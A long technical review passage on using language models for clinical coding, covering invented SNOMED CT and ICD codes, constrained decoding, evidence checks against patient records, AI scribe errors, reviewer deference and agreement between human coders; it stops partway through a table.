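In a newer study, *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications*, Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea (2026) also gave models official descriptions and found that openly available models still recall codes poorly. The best, Llama-3.1-70B, produced the right code for 31.9 percent of ICD-10 entries and 0.3 percent of ICD-11 entries. The researchers deliberately gave the models no reference material, because a lookup would make the task "largely trivial". The results are a good reason not to rely on a model's memory, but they are little evidence of how well a system would do if it could search the official list.

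Other studies started from clinical content instead of official descriptions. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Take Over SNOMED Coding?*, Schmid, Bartschke and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o, for the SNOMED CT names and codes of 23 items from a German COVID-19 dataset. Only 31 percent of the items evaluated had a name and code that both existed and matched, though this figure is imprecise because the sample was so small. All four models invented codes, and the two that ran locally never produced a correct pair.

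In *Performance evaluation of Meditron3-70B in medical coding*, Galland-Decker, Usenbacher and colleagues asked a model trained on medical texts for SNOMED CT and ICD-10 codes for 200 fictitious emergency patients. Physicians and nurses rated only 2 percent of the answers acceptable for relevance and completeness, although they rated the model's understanding of the question as good in 76 percent of cases. Medical training evidently did not teach the model the codes. The study did not report how many of the codes were invented.

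Born and colleagues report the most recent rates, for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to find clinical phrases in hospital discharge summaries and give each one a SNOMED CT code. In one version they produced the codes from memory, and in another, software offered them the five codes whose official names were closest to the phrase.

| Measure | From memory | With five candidates |
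|---|---|---|
| Codes that were invented | 11–18% | Almost none |
| Model's codes that were correct (precision) | 68–72% | 16–20% |
| Correct codes that the model found (recall) | 32–55% | 23–25% |
| Text overlap, averaged over concepts | 5–9% | 12–15% |

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes. GPT-5.2 produced none, and each Claude model produced one. But precision and recall fell while the measure based on overlapping text rose, so it is unclear whether the output became better or worse overall. It was poor by every measure. The model could choose only from the five candidates the search returned, so it could not choose the right code if the search missed it. Born and colleagues did not tune the search.

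The accuracy figures need some caution because Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing product, and they used that product to help label the test records. They acknowledge that this favours their own system. The rates of invented codes are more trustworthy because they depend only on whether a code is in the SNOMED CT release.

A better search may give better results. *Large language models as medical code selectors* reports a test in which 33 models chose primary care codes from a search engine's results. Most models invented almost no codes, and 28 scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The task was easier because the classification is much coarser than SNOMED CT. The two studies therefore do not show how much of the difference came from the search.

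Many invented codes are easy to catch. The last digit of a SNOMED CT identifier is a check digit, calculated from the digits before it. In most of Born and colleagues' tests, more than 99 percent of the malformed identifiers had the wrong check digit, so software could reject them without consulting the list. Asking the model for the concept's name as well as its code also lets software check whether the two match. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, GPT-4o gave 117 terms for 27 patient images, and 67 of the terms had the wrong identifier.

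Some codes outside the permitted list are real codes from other vocabularies. For MCV, the average size of a patient's red blood cells, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave 787-2, which is the right code in LOINC but not a SNOMED CT code. Software could translate or flag it. Constrained decoding would instead force the model to write some SNOMED CT code, leaving no LOINC code to translate or flag.

Real codes used wrongly are much harder to find than non-existent ones. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* found that GPT-5 produced both about equally often. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that most near misses in ICD-10-CM occur in the last one or two levels of the hierarchy, where a wrong code can easily still be valid. Restricting output to valid codes would not have prevented one case in which a model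 misread an ordinary haemoglobin result as haemoglobin A1c, a test for diabetes, and coded the patient as diabetic.

### When valid outputs are wrong

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured what happens to a model's answers when software enforces their format. He tested three small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The tasks were short and artificial, such as working out how many balls were left in a box or who was holding a key. In one version, the prompt asked for the answer in JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs. In another, constrained decoding enforced the format.

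| Result | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer that software could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid format but wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The number of usable correct answers hardly changed, because many of the correct answers in the first version were in a broken format. Software would have rejected 38.5 percent of the outputs without enforcement, but it accepted every output with enforcement, and almost all of the additional accepted outputs were wrong. This resembles the worst case in the earlier example, where every invented code became a valid but wrong one.

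In a second test, Ray had one of these models turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries had a valid format whether or not the software enforced it, but enforcing it reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5 to 48.0 percent. A calendar program would have accepted all 104 incorrect entries, 102 of which were wrong only in the duration. In one case, the request was for a 30-minute meeting and the model entered 180 minutes.

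One model, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the restriction. It had more room to improve because it had often failed to produce the format when the prompt only asked for it. Even so, its share of valid but wrong outputs rose by 37.4 percentage points. Its accuracy also differed between two programs that enforced the format, which suggests that designers should test the software they will use.

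These results come from very small models, and none of the tasks was medical. Ray also tested a model with 3 billion parameters, whose accuracy fell from 39.0 to 23.7 percent, but he does not claim to know whether the effect disappears in larger models. The figures therefore don't indicate how much accuracy a large commercial model would lose when coding hospital records, but they do show that accuracy can fall even as validity rises.

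In other experiments, restrictions usually helped. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting the details from a receipt. Constrained decoding made every output valid. It also made the contents more accurate for four models, and the fifth was already almost perfect. The smallest Llama model improved from 77.1 to 98.6 percent. Many of the original errors were in format, such as a price written as text instead of a number, and a restriction can correct those directly.

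The restriction did not correct misunderstandings. One task required the model to search the web and send an email. The smallest model requested only the search, which the rules allowed because they required at least one action. Another model requested both and got full marks, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A coding system can fail as the smallest model did, by returning one valid code for a patient who needs two.

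Xu and Bouyarmane compared six models on four sets of 42 to 150 labels. The most accurate method used constrained decoding in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and label set. Constrained decoding helped most with weak models that often gave labels outside the list. In the other three combinations, it lowered the accuracy of stronger models that rarely gave such labels, by up to about five points.

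The type of task may explain part of the disagreement with Ray. Arithmetic suffers if a model has to answer before it has worked through the problem, while extraction mostly involves putting the right text in the right place. But the calendar test was also mostly extraction, and the restriction hurt performance badly there. Designers can't tell from the type of task alone whether a restriction will help. To find out, they can run their system on the same records with and without the restriction, then check which codes replaced the invented ones.

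### Refusing to give a code

A model restricted to a list of valid codes cannot answer that none of them applies unless the designer adds that option. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether adding it is enough. He gave small models requests and a set of ten tools, which are programs a model can call. For half of the requests one tool was suitable, and for the other half the right answer was "None". Constrained decoding limited the output to the ten tool names and "None", so the models could always decline to choose a tool.

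However, under the restriction, the models refused fewer of the requests they should have refused. Lee tested three models in English and Korean, and correct refusals fell clearly in four of the six combinations of model and language and rose clearly in none. The smallest model correctly refused 65.0 percent of the unsuitable English requests when writing freely, but only 35.5 percent under the restriction. The models also chose the right tool more often in all six combinations, so a test that included only requests with a suitable tool would have shown only improvement.

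Part of the loss came from shortening the answers. In a third version, Lee let the models write freely but stopped them after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, the cutoff reduced correct refusals by 20.0 points, and adding the list of permitted answers restored 19.5. Comparing only free writing with constrained decoding would have shown almost no effect. In most of the restored refusals, the shortened answer had been unreadable, so Lee concludes that the restriction repaired the output without improving the model's judgement.

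The 33 models tested on primary care codes also rarely selected "no code", and they sometimes assigned a code to an unintelligible phrase. A test that includes only records with a correct code will not reveal this failure.

### Keeping the warning

One remedy is to let the model reason freely and restrict only its final answer. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unrestricted draft, then add the draft to the prompt and apply constrained decoding. A model asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a fixed format answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 rather than x. It gave the correct answer, 14, after writing a draft. Across six models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, average accuracy was 43.5 percent with this method and 32.9 percent with ordinary constrained decoding.

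Ray recommends the same approach, which he calls "reason free, constrain late". In a small comparison of four models, 40.7 percent of answers were correct with this approach, against 26.8 percent when the software enforced the format from the start. But it does not help every model. Xu and Bouyarmane found that reasoning first raised one model's accuracy on a set of questions from 41.6 to 63.1 percent but lowered another's from 72.9 to 60.4 percent. The final answer was restricted in both cases.

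In clinical coding, saving the draft can also help reviewers catch unsupported codes. In the example of the blank diagnosis, the model could write that the note gives no diagnosis before the restriction forces it to choose a code. A reviewer or a software search could then find that warning. The draft may be wrong, so it doesn't replace a comparison with the patient's record.

The second remedy is to permit "no code" as an answer. Separate entries for a record without a diagnosis, a contradictory record and a condition missing from the code system are helpful because each calls for a different response. The prompt should describe these entries. Otherwise the model may assign high probability to a sentence such as "The note gives no diagnosis", which the software still blocks. Since Lee found that models underuse the option to refuse, designers should test the system on records with no supportable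 code and count how many it correctly leaves uncoded.

The third remedy is to log the blocked probability, 1 − α, with each code. In the earlier example, it was 0.90 for the note without a diagnosis and 0.02 for the clear note, so it distinguishes two outputs that otherwise look identical. The log should cover every step, because in the sepsis and urinary infection example the software blocked nothing at the first token and 90 percent of the probability at the second.

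The blocked probability can be high for reasons other than doubt about the patient. For example, a model may tend to begin with "The code is", which the software blocks even if the right code would have followed. Saving the most probable blocked tokens lets a reviewer distinguish such openings from signs of doubt. Measuring the blocked probability after the model writes a draft may also help, because Reddy and colleagues found that a draft makes the required format more probable.

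Lee compared the blocked probability at the first token with the harm done to each answer. In this exploratory analysis, the blocked probability strongly predicted harm only above about 0.48. That threshold comes from small models choosing tools, so designers of a coding system would need to set their own by having people review a sample of records and finding where errors begin to rise.

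## Checking each code against the patient's record

A log of blocked probability can show a reviewer which codes to doubt, but somebody has to compare a doubtful code with the patient's record to find out whether it is right.

A careful check of one code starts with the easiest steps, the existence check and the rule check. The coding system must then produce an evidence span, the exact words in the record that it cites as support. A model or a person judges whether those words, read in context, support the code. If any part of this is missing, the system abstains, which means it withholds approval and records what was missing.

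### Rules first, then the record

In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) built this procedure for doctors' bills. Each bill has a treatment date, the doctor's free-text notes, and a list of service codes with quantities. Their code catalogue is invented but follows the structure of a German fee schedule. The codes stand for services such as injections, not diagnoses, but the steps would be the same for ICD-10-CM.

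The first layer is ordinary software. It looks for the release of the catalogue that was valid on the treatment date, and stops without calling the model if it finds none or several. Otherwise it checks that the release contains each code, that the total quantity claimed under each code is within the permitted maximum, and that no codes exclude each other. In the invented catalogue, the limit for taking blood from a vein rises from two samples to three on January 1, 2025, so a bill for three samples fails if the blood was taken in November 2024 and passes if it was taken in October 2025.

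The second layer is a language model, which assesses one item at a time. It receives the documentation, the code, the quantity, the catalogue's description of the service, and a list of details the documentation must contain, such as how long an infusion lasted. It returns one of three verdicts: the documentation supports the item, contradicts it, or lacks a required detail.

For the first two verdicts, the model must also quote the documentation. Software keeps a quote only if it appears word for word in the documentation and contains at least one letter or digit. If no quote survives, the software changes the verdict to "decision basis incomplete" and stores the original verdict beside it. Hölter and colleagues call this step the evidence gate. A "missing detail" verdict needs no quote because there is no text to quote.

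| Finding | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity too high, or codes exclude each other | Software | Not supported |
| No single valid release, or code not in it | Software | Not evaluable |
| Documentation contradicts an item | Model | Not supported |
| Documentation lacks a required detail | Model | Insufficient documentation |
| No usable verdict, or no valid quote | Software | Not evaluable |
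| All rules pass and every item has support | Both | Supported |

If a bill produces several findings, "not supported" takes priority, followed by "not evaluable" and then "insufficient documentation". A gap in the evidence therefore always blocks approval, a design engineers call failing closed, but it does not block rejection. If a bill breaks a quantity limit, the software rejects it even when the model has failed to assess one of the items.

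One test case shows why the rules alone are not enough. A bill from September 2024 claims two blood samples, which is within the limit, but the doctor documented only one. The first layer passes the bill because the error shows only when the bill is compared with the documentation.

### The test on 36 bills

Hölter and colleagues tested the procedure on 36 invented bills with 83 items. Claude Fable 5 drafted the bills and the correct answers, and two of the researchers revised them. Nine bills deserved approval. The other 27 broke a rule, used a code or date the catalogue did not cover, contained a contradiction or lacked a detail. Four openly available models each processed every bill once. For comparison, each model also judged every bill in a single request, with the whole catalogue in the prompt and no software checks.

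| Model | Correct, single request | Correct, two layers | Wrongly approved, single request | Wrongly approved, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 35 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma (27B) | 19 | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 32 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 32 | 28 | 0 | 1 |

MedGemma benefited most from the two layers, approving five of the 27 bills that it should have stopped, down from 14 in a single request. Gemma got worse, falling from 35 correct outcomes to 28, though it never wrongly approved a bill. All eight of its errors with two layers were good bills that it stopped or bad bills that it stopped for the wrong reason. An insurer might accept that, but doctors would wait longer for payment and staff would have more bills to sort out by hand.

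The two versions differed in how they divided the work, what information the prompt contained and how the answer was formatted, so the test can't show which change made Gemma do worse. It may have done worse because a single wrong finding can change the outcome of a whole bill. If a model judged each item correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get every item right on only 73 percent of three-item bills.

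Another possible cause is the lists of required details. For treating a small wound, the catalogue lists "small, superficial, uncomplicated". One test bill describes a small, uncomplicated cut, which the researchers count as enough, but a model that requires all three words would report a missing detail. When the researchers removed the lists, Gemma's score rose from 28 to 31, but Gemma wrongly approved two bills. It also recognised only seven of the 14 items with a missing detail, down from 13 with the lists. The other three models also recognised fewer of these items. Designers should keep such lists but state whether the record must contain every detail or only one of them.

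### Easier to inspect without being more accurate

A reviewer can easily inspect a decision if they can see which findings led to it, but the decision is accurate only if those findings are true and complete. The two-layer design guarantees that the outcome follows from the findings. However, most of the findings about the documentation still come from a model that can misread it.

One bill contained the code I1, which is not in the catalogue. In a single request, Qwen3 (14B) reported that no rule applied to I1 but approved the bill. With two layers, the software recorded the same gap and returned "not evaluable". This design kept the outcome consistent with the finding, but if the model had misread a sentence in the documentation, the outcome would have been based on that mistake.

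The evidence gate can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one when the model gives no quote. Another bill included an examination that the doctor had documented as not performed. Gemma correctly reported a contradiction but gave no quote, so the bill ended as "not evaluable" instead of "not supported". Across all four models, with and without the lists of details, the gate blocked 21 verdicts in 632 assessments, and 19 of the 21 had been correct.

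Still, a reviewer who opens that bill can see that the model found a contradiction but didn't quote it. The reviewer can quickly find the sentence in a short note, whereas a bare "not evaluable" would give no hint of what to look for. Hölter and colleagues did not test the system with real reviewers, so it is not known whether such records help them work faster or better.

The gate is also easy to pass, because a single matching letter is enough. In the earlier invented case, the physician wrote "urinary tract infection; sepsis considered and ruled out". A system that proposed A41.9 could quote "sepsis" from the note, and the gate would accept it. Only the model's own judgement could then prevent a false sepsis code.

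### Quotes for right and wrong codes

The system in *KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) must support each ICD-10-CM code it selects with one or two verbatim quotes from the patient's hospital discharge note. GPT-4o first lists the diagnoses in the note, along with the words that support each one. Search software then finds an average of 467 candidate codes per note, and a second model ranks them and cuts the list to about 49. Finally, GPT-4o reads the note again with the candidates, their official descriptions and some related coding rules, and selects the codes and quotes.

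On 61 notes, the final reading cut the list to about ten candidate codes per note and raised the share of correct codes from 11 to 48 percent. It also discarded some correct codes, so the share of reference codes the system found fell from 62 to 53 percent. The coding rules helped with the few codes that depended on them, such as combination codes. The system found 20 of these 30, while two other methods found six and three.

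The system gave 286 correct codes and 304 wrong ones. Every correct code had a quote, and for 90.6 percent of them, at least one quote contained the words that professional coders had marked as evidence. Chen and colleagues did not score the quotes for the wrong codes, because the professional coders had marked no evidence for codes they did not assign.

Those 304 quotes matter more to a reviewer. The prompt required a quote for every selected code, so a reviewer would see about ten codes per note, all with quotes, and about half of the codes would be wrong. The quotes would help the reviewer tell right codes from wrong ones only if the quotes for wrong codes were visibly weaker. A designer can test this by giving reviewers the quotes for both right and wrong codes and counting how many wrong codes they approve.

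Chen and colleagues also handle doubt differently from Hölter and colleagues. GPT-4o rates each code it selects as "supported" or "possible", where "possible" means the condition is clinically plausible but less explicit in the note, and the system reports both kinds. This may catch conditions that a stricter system would miss, but the official US rules require a diagnosis from the provider, however plausible the condition looks. Keeping the rating next to each code would let a reviewer check the "possible" ones first.

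### What "zero hallucination" leaves out

*Hybrid-Code v2* calls its system "zero-hallucination" in its full title, but this refers only to Type I hallucinations, the invented codes that its lookup rejects. It also reports a 12 percent share of Type II hallucinations, which are valid but wrong codes, in its results table.

The figures in *Hybrid-Code v2* should be read with caution. The share of correct codes is 92 percent in the abstract but 88 percent in the results table. The table also lists 90 percent correct codes and 18 percent invented ones for one version of GPT-4, but an invented code cannot be correct, so the two shares cannot total more than 100 percent. In another test, switching off only the check for negation raised the share of invented codes from zero to 8 percent, even though the lookup was still on and should have rejected all of them. The proof that a lookup blocks invented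 codes is sound, but the system in the experiment may not have met the proof's assumptions.

After the lookup, the system checks for evidence in the note, negation, signs that the condition is in the past, and codes that exclude each other. The first three checks use word patterns and similarity scores, so they can wrongly accept or reject a code. The work also states as a formal result that every code has supporting evidence in the note, but this is true by definition, because whatever the evidence check accepts counts as evidence. The check accepts even clinical findings that merely fit the code, such as low blood pressure for sepsis, although low blood pressure also fits many other conditions.

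The exclusion check is exact, but it can still reject correct codes. It blocks every pair of codes with an Excludes1 note, including pairs that the official rules allow as exceptions, such as the codes for a patient who has both sleep-related teeth grinding and painful menstruation of psychological origin.

Omissions do not count as hallucinations. The system's reported coverage of 85 percent means that it gave at least one correct code for 85 percent of the notes. A note counts as covered even if the system missed nine other codes in it.

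A second AI model may not notice what is missing either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges of clinical notes are much better at verifying what a note contains than at noticing what it lacks. They did better when they had to give a verdict on each fact in a list. A coding system could likewise list every condition in the record and check whether any code covers it. KREL already lists diagnoses in its first step, so software could flag each one that ends up without a code.

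### How an exact quote can mislead

Even when professional coders choose the evidence, a quote often makes little sense alone. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) analysed records from 302 hospital admissions in which coders had marked the evidence for each code. The marked spans were about two words long. That is enough for "hypertension", but one span marked for the code for a personal history of nicotine dependence was "in the distant past", and smoking was mentioned elsewhere in the sentence.

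Most codes also had evidence that shared few or no words with the official description, so software can't test a quote by comparing their wording. And one quote may be a small part of what the record contains on the subject. A team of coders who marked everything relevant to each code marked almost three times as many spans per document as a team who marked only enough evidence to justify it.

Beckh and colleagues also compared the coders' evidence with the words that had most influenced two coding models. The better model picked out at least one of the same words in roughly 80 percent of cases, though exact matches were much less common. In about half of the complete mismatches, the model had picked out another mention of the same condition. An unexpected quote from the system is therefore not enough reason to reject a code. Very short quotes deserve more suspicion, since the models were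 more often wrong when they picked out fewer words.

In the following invented examples, every quote appears word for word in the record and every code exists.

| Text in the record | Quote | Proposed code | What the quote hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sepsis considered and ruled out" | "Sepsis" | A41.9, sepsis | The physician rejected the diagnosis |
| "Mother died of breast cancer" | "breast cancer" | C50.919, breast cancer | The disease was the mother's |
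| "Stroke in 2011, full recovery" | "Stroke" | I63.9, acute stroke | The stroke is long over |
| "Acute kidney injury, improving", copied from a note about an earlier admission | The whole phrase | N17.9, acute kidney failure | The text is about another hospital stay |

Quoting the whole sentence would expose the first three errors. It would not help if the physician had just listed "sepsis" under the heading "Ruled out", so the system should also show the heading.

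Old conditions are harder, because doctors use the same phrase for past and present illness. *Hybrid-Code v2* includes a constructed example in which "history of atrial fibrillation" refers to a heart rhythm problem that is no longer present, so the correct output is no code. In a second constructed example, a woman with a "history of asthma" arrives with an acute attack, and the correct output includes asthma. A rule that rejects every condition after "history of" would get the second patient wrong. Some past conditions, such as past smoking, have their own codes, so the correct output may be a different code.

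Copied text is the hardest to detect from the quote alone, because the copy is identical to the original. If a clinician pastes the same sentence into five daily notes, a system can return five matching quotes from one observation. The system can store each quote with its note's date and author, search earlier notes for the same passage, and show the reviewer where it first appeared. The reviewer can then look for new evidence, such as a recent test or treatment, although even a recent laboratory value can leave a diagnosis clinically doubtful.

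### When an AI scribe wrote the note

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the resulting 565 notes with the transcripts. Claude Opus 5 proposed possible errors, then it and GPT-5.5 reviewed the more important ones, with instructions to reject any they could reasonably dispute. At least one error withstood this review in 31.3 percent of the notes.

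Several kinds of error could directly support a false code. Two of the scribes recorded what patients said on the telephone as physical examination findings. In one of these calls, the clinician said that an examination was not possible, but the note describes a rash under the physical examination heading. In another consultation, the scribe documented an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as done that day, although the clinician still had to arrange it. In a third, the clinician mentioned a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and two scribes recorded the splint as applied.

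Suppose a coding system reads the note about the ECG and proposes a code for performing one. The code exists and breaks no rule, the quote matches the note exactly, and a reviewer who reads the entire note will find clear support for the code. The code passes every check because it and its evidence come from the same mistake. A second AI model that reads the same note adds no independent evidence.

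Scribe errors can also make a correct code fail the check against the record. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the resulting advice. A reviewer comparing the code for gastroenteritis with that note would have to reject it.

The rate of 31.3 percent depends heavily on what counts as an error. In a sample of the notes, 9.3 percent of the proposed errors were confirmed under the strict instructions and 79.0 percent under lenient ones. Many of the consultations used actors or invented scenarios, and the scribes had no access to a patient record. A record might have kept the scribes from making up names, sexes and dates, and leaving out those errors lowers the rate to 24.8 percent. Physicians' notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's own comparison, which found unsupported statements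 in 31 percent of its AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes.

Physicians are supposed to correct the draft before they sign it. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, points out that every such note carries the physician's signature and that auditors have begun to read these notes closely. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, writes that the mistakes can be hard to detect and that clinicians remain responsible for them. The signature also matters for coding. US rules accept the provider's statement as sufficient, so a scribe's mistake becomes valid support for a code once the physician signs.

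A reviewer can break this circle only with evidence that did not pass through the scribe. For an ECG, that could be the tracing or the machine's log. For a diagnosis, it could be the recording of the consultation, a laboratory result or a nurse's measurement. Designers can also mark which sentences the scribe drafted and which the physician wrote or changed, so a reviewer knows when a quote needs outside support.

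### The human reviewer

Most designs leave the final decision to a person. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI tool affects that person's work. Their tool, Easy-ICD, suggests five to seven codes for a note, and the coder chooses from them. Fifteen participants from Norway and Sweden each coded ten long and ten short Swedish discharge summaries. One group used the tool only for the short summaries and the other only for the long ones.

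| Result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Long notes, median time | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds |
| Long notes, correct | 62% | 67% |
| Short notes, median time | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Short notes, correct | 60% | 70% |

For long notes, the researchers estimated a median time saving of 123 seconds, or 46 percent. The time difference for short notes was not statistically significant, nor was the gain in accuracy for either length. With only 15 participants, the trial could not measure accuracy precisely. For long notes, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 11 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of 20.

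The time saving is also less certain than it looks. Each participant coded the long notes either with the tool or without it, so the trial compared different people. Six of the nine who worked without the tool were Norwegian, while five of the six who used it were Swedish. The notes were in Swedish, so some of the difference may come from reading a foreign language. The groups swapped for the short notes, which could have hidden a real saving there. The analysis also treated 150 coded notes as independent observations, although each person had coded ten of them, which makes the result seem more certain than it is.

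The task was easier than ordinary hospital coding in one respect, because the tool covered only 415 codes for digestive diseases. Participants who used it still got about a third of the notes wrong. They might have accepted bad suggestions or rejected good ones. The software logged whether they accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion, but Chomutare and colleagues did not report the counts. Without them, it is also unclear whether coders saved time by searching less for codes, which would be harmless, or by spending too little time reading the notes.

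The study of AI scribes provides weak evidence that reviewers may accept too much. Fox and colleagues showed a physician 21 errors that their AI reviewers had confirmed and nine that the AI reviewers had rejected, without revealing which were which. The physician accepted 20 of the confirmed errors and all nine rejected ones. A second clinician, who had no part in the study, was shown 12 confirmed errors and four rejected ones and accepted them all. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether nearly all the errors were real or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a system flags. The rejected items didn't help settle this, because the AI reviewers had often rejected them as too minor to count rather than as false.

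A proper test of deference requires suggestions that are known to be wrong. A hospital could add wrong codes with convincing quotes to a set of past records and ask some coders to review them, while other coders code the same records without suggestions. If the first group approved the wrong code for 25 percent of the records and the second group chose it for 5 percent, the effect of the suggestion would be 20 percentage points.

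If the effect is large, coders can choose their own codes before they see the system's, so the suggestions can't influence their first reading. Software can then show them only the disagreements. This takes up much of the time the tool was meant to save, so a hospital might use it only for a random sample of records and for the codes where an error would do the most harm.

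## How far human coders agree with each other

A test of coders' deference, like a test of an AI coder's accuracy, needs a reference standard, which is a set of codes known to be right. Researchers usually get this set from human coders. If two competent coders would code the same record differently, an AI system can't match both, so its score depends partly on which coder the evaluator asked.

### Why published error rates range from 0 to 80 percent

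O'Malley and colleagues collected error rates for ICD codes from three decades of studies.

| Studies from | Reported error rates |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 20 to 80% |
| 1980s | About 20% on average, mostly below 50% |
| 1990s | 0 to 70% |

The papers behind the table's first row appeared between 1977 and 1988, and one of them used hospital stays from 1984 and 1985. The rows therefore overlap in time, which makes the apparent improvement after the 1970s less certain.

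O'Malley and colleagues attribute most of the spread to differences in method. The studies covered different conditions and versions of ICD, and some compared more digits of each code than others. The error rate also depends on what a study counts. Suppose an auditor reviews a hospital stay with ten codes and changes one secondary diagnosis. The error rate is 10 percent if the auditor counts codes and 100 percent if they count records. If they count payment groups, it is zero unless the change moves the stay to a different group.

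In a 1985 study that O'Malley and colleagues cite, 11 experienced coders reviewed 471 records, knowing that someone would check their work. They differed in at least one data field for more than half of the records. Because a record has many fields, the coders could still have agreed on most of them.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study* (1988) checked whether hospitals' codes put Medicare stays in the right payment group, or DRG. Medical records specialists recoded 7,050 stays from 239 hospitals after clerks had taped over the hospitals' codes. If the new codes led to a different DRG, a physician who did not know the assigned codes reviewed the record. The hospitals' codes had produced the wrong DRG in 20.8 percent of stays.

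The specialists had instructions to ignore marginal problems and honest differences of judgement, so this figure is closer to a true error rate than a simple count of differences. In 61.7 percent of the errors, the hospital received too much money, whereas random mistakes would have favoured it about half the time. The auditors did not investigate motives.

In a follow-up, the Office of Inspector General found DRG errors in 14.7 percent of stays from 1988. Hospitals' own estimates are much lower. *Benchmarking variation in coding accuracy across the United States* (2003) surveyed information managers, and about 87 percent of them estimated that less than 5 percent of their institution's records had errors serious enough to change the DRG. Coding may have improved since 1988, but the managers were also estimating errors that their hospitals may not have looked for, which is a good reason to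 prefer blinded recoding.

Choosing an incorrect code for a written diagnosis caused only 12 percent of the DRG errors. Diagnoses or codes in the wrong order caused 27 percent, and the physician's choice of diagnosis or procedure caused 48 percent. In one example from the HHS Office of Inspector General, a physician gives acute pancreatitis as the main diagnosis, but the record mentions no pain or pain medication and shows a normal result on the relevant blood test. The auditors also blamed the coder for not asking the physician about it. A coder following the current US rules would accept the physician's diagnosis, so whether such a case is a coding error depends on whether the auditor is doing a record check or a clinical check.

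### Kappa and alpha

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of records the coders agree on, and Pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

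In an invented example, two coders read the same 100 records and decide whether each one supports a code for sepsis.

| | Coder B: sepsis | Coder B: no sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: sepsis | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Coder A: no sepsis | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The coders agree on 85 records, so Pₒ is 0.85. Coder A finds sepsis in 15 percent of records and coder B in 20 percent. By chance, both would find it in 0.15 × 0.20 = 3 percent of records, and neither would find it in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent. Pₑ is the sum of these, 0.71, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48.

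The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which patients had sepsis, which is easy to miss in the 85 percent agreement. At least one coder found sepsis in 25 records, but both found it in only ten. Most of their agreement was about patients who plainly did not have sepsis.

Kappa also depends on how common the condition is. If each coder had found sepsis in about half of the records and they had still agreed on 85 percent of them, chance agreement would have been about 50 percent and kappa 0.70. Comparing kappas from different groups of patients is therefore risky.

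In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, two coders matched ICD-10 categories to SNOMED CT concepts and rated how well each pair corresponded. Their ratings agreed 89 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.49. Each coder gave the top rating to more than 85 percent of the pairs, so chance alone would have produced agreement on more than three-quarters of them.

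Coders choosing among thousands of codes rarely agree by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is close to the raw percentage agreement. The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a record supports a given code.

Many studies of SNOMED CT use Krippendorff's alpha instead, which works with any number of coders and with missing answers:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha uses the same scale as kappa. With alpha, researchers can also count two similar codes as a smaller disagreement than two completely different ones.

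### What ICD coders disagree about

Peng, Eastwood and colleagues, in *Coding reliability and agreement of international classification of disease, 10th revision (ICD-10)*, compared hospital coders with auditors in 11 emergency departments in Alberta, Canada. The auditors independently chose a main diagnosis code for 1,636 visits from late 2013. They agreed with the hospital coders on the first three characters of the code for 86.5 percent of visits (kappa 0.86) and on the first four for 82.2 percent (kappa 0.82).

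Agreement on four characters ranged from 57.9 percent at one hospital to 93.4 percent at another. It averaged 91.1 percent in Calgary and 68.6 percent in Edmonton. The gap between the cities could come from the auditors as much as from the hospitals, because one experienced coordinator audited every record from Calgary, while elsewhere students did the first audit and experienced coordinators validated their work.

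A nurse and a coding specialist sorted the disagreements into six groups.

| Difference between the two codes | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different codes for the same condition | 23.6% | "Other chest pain" and "chest pain, unspecified" |
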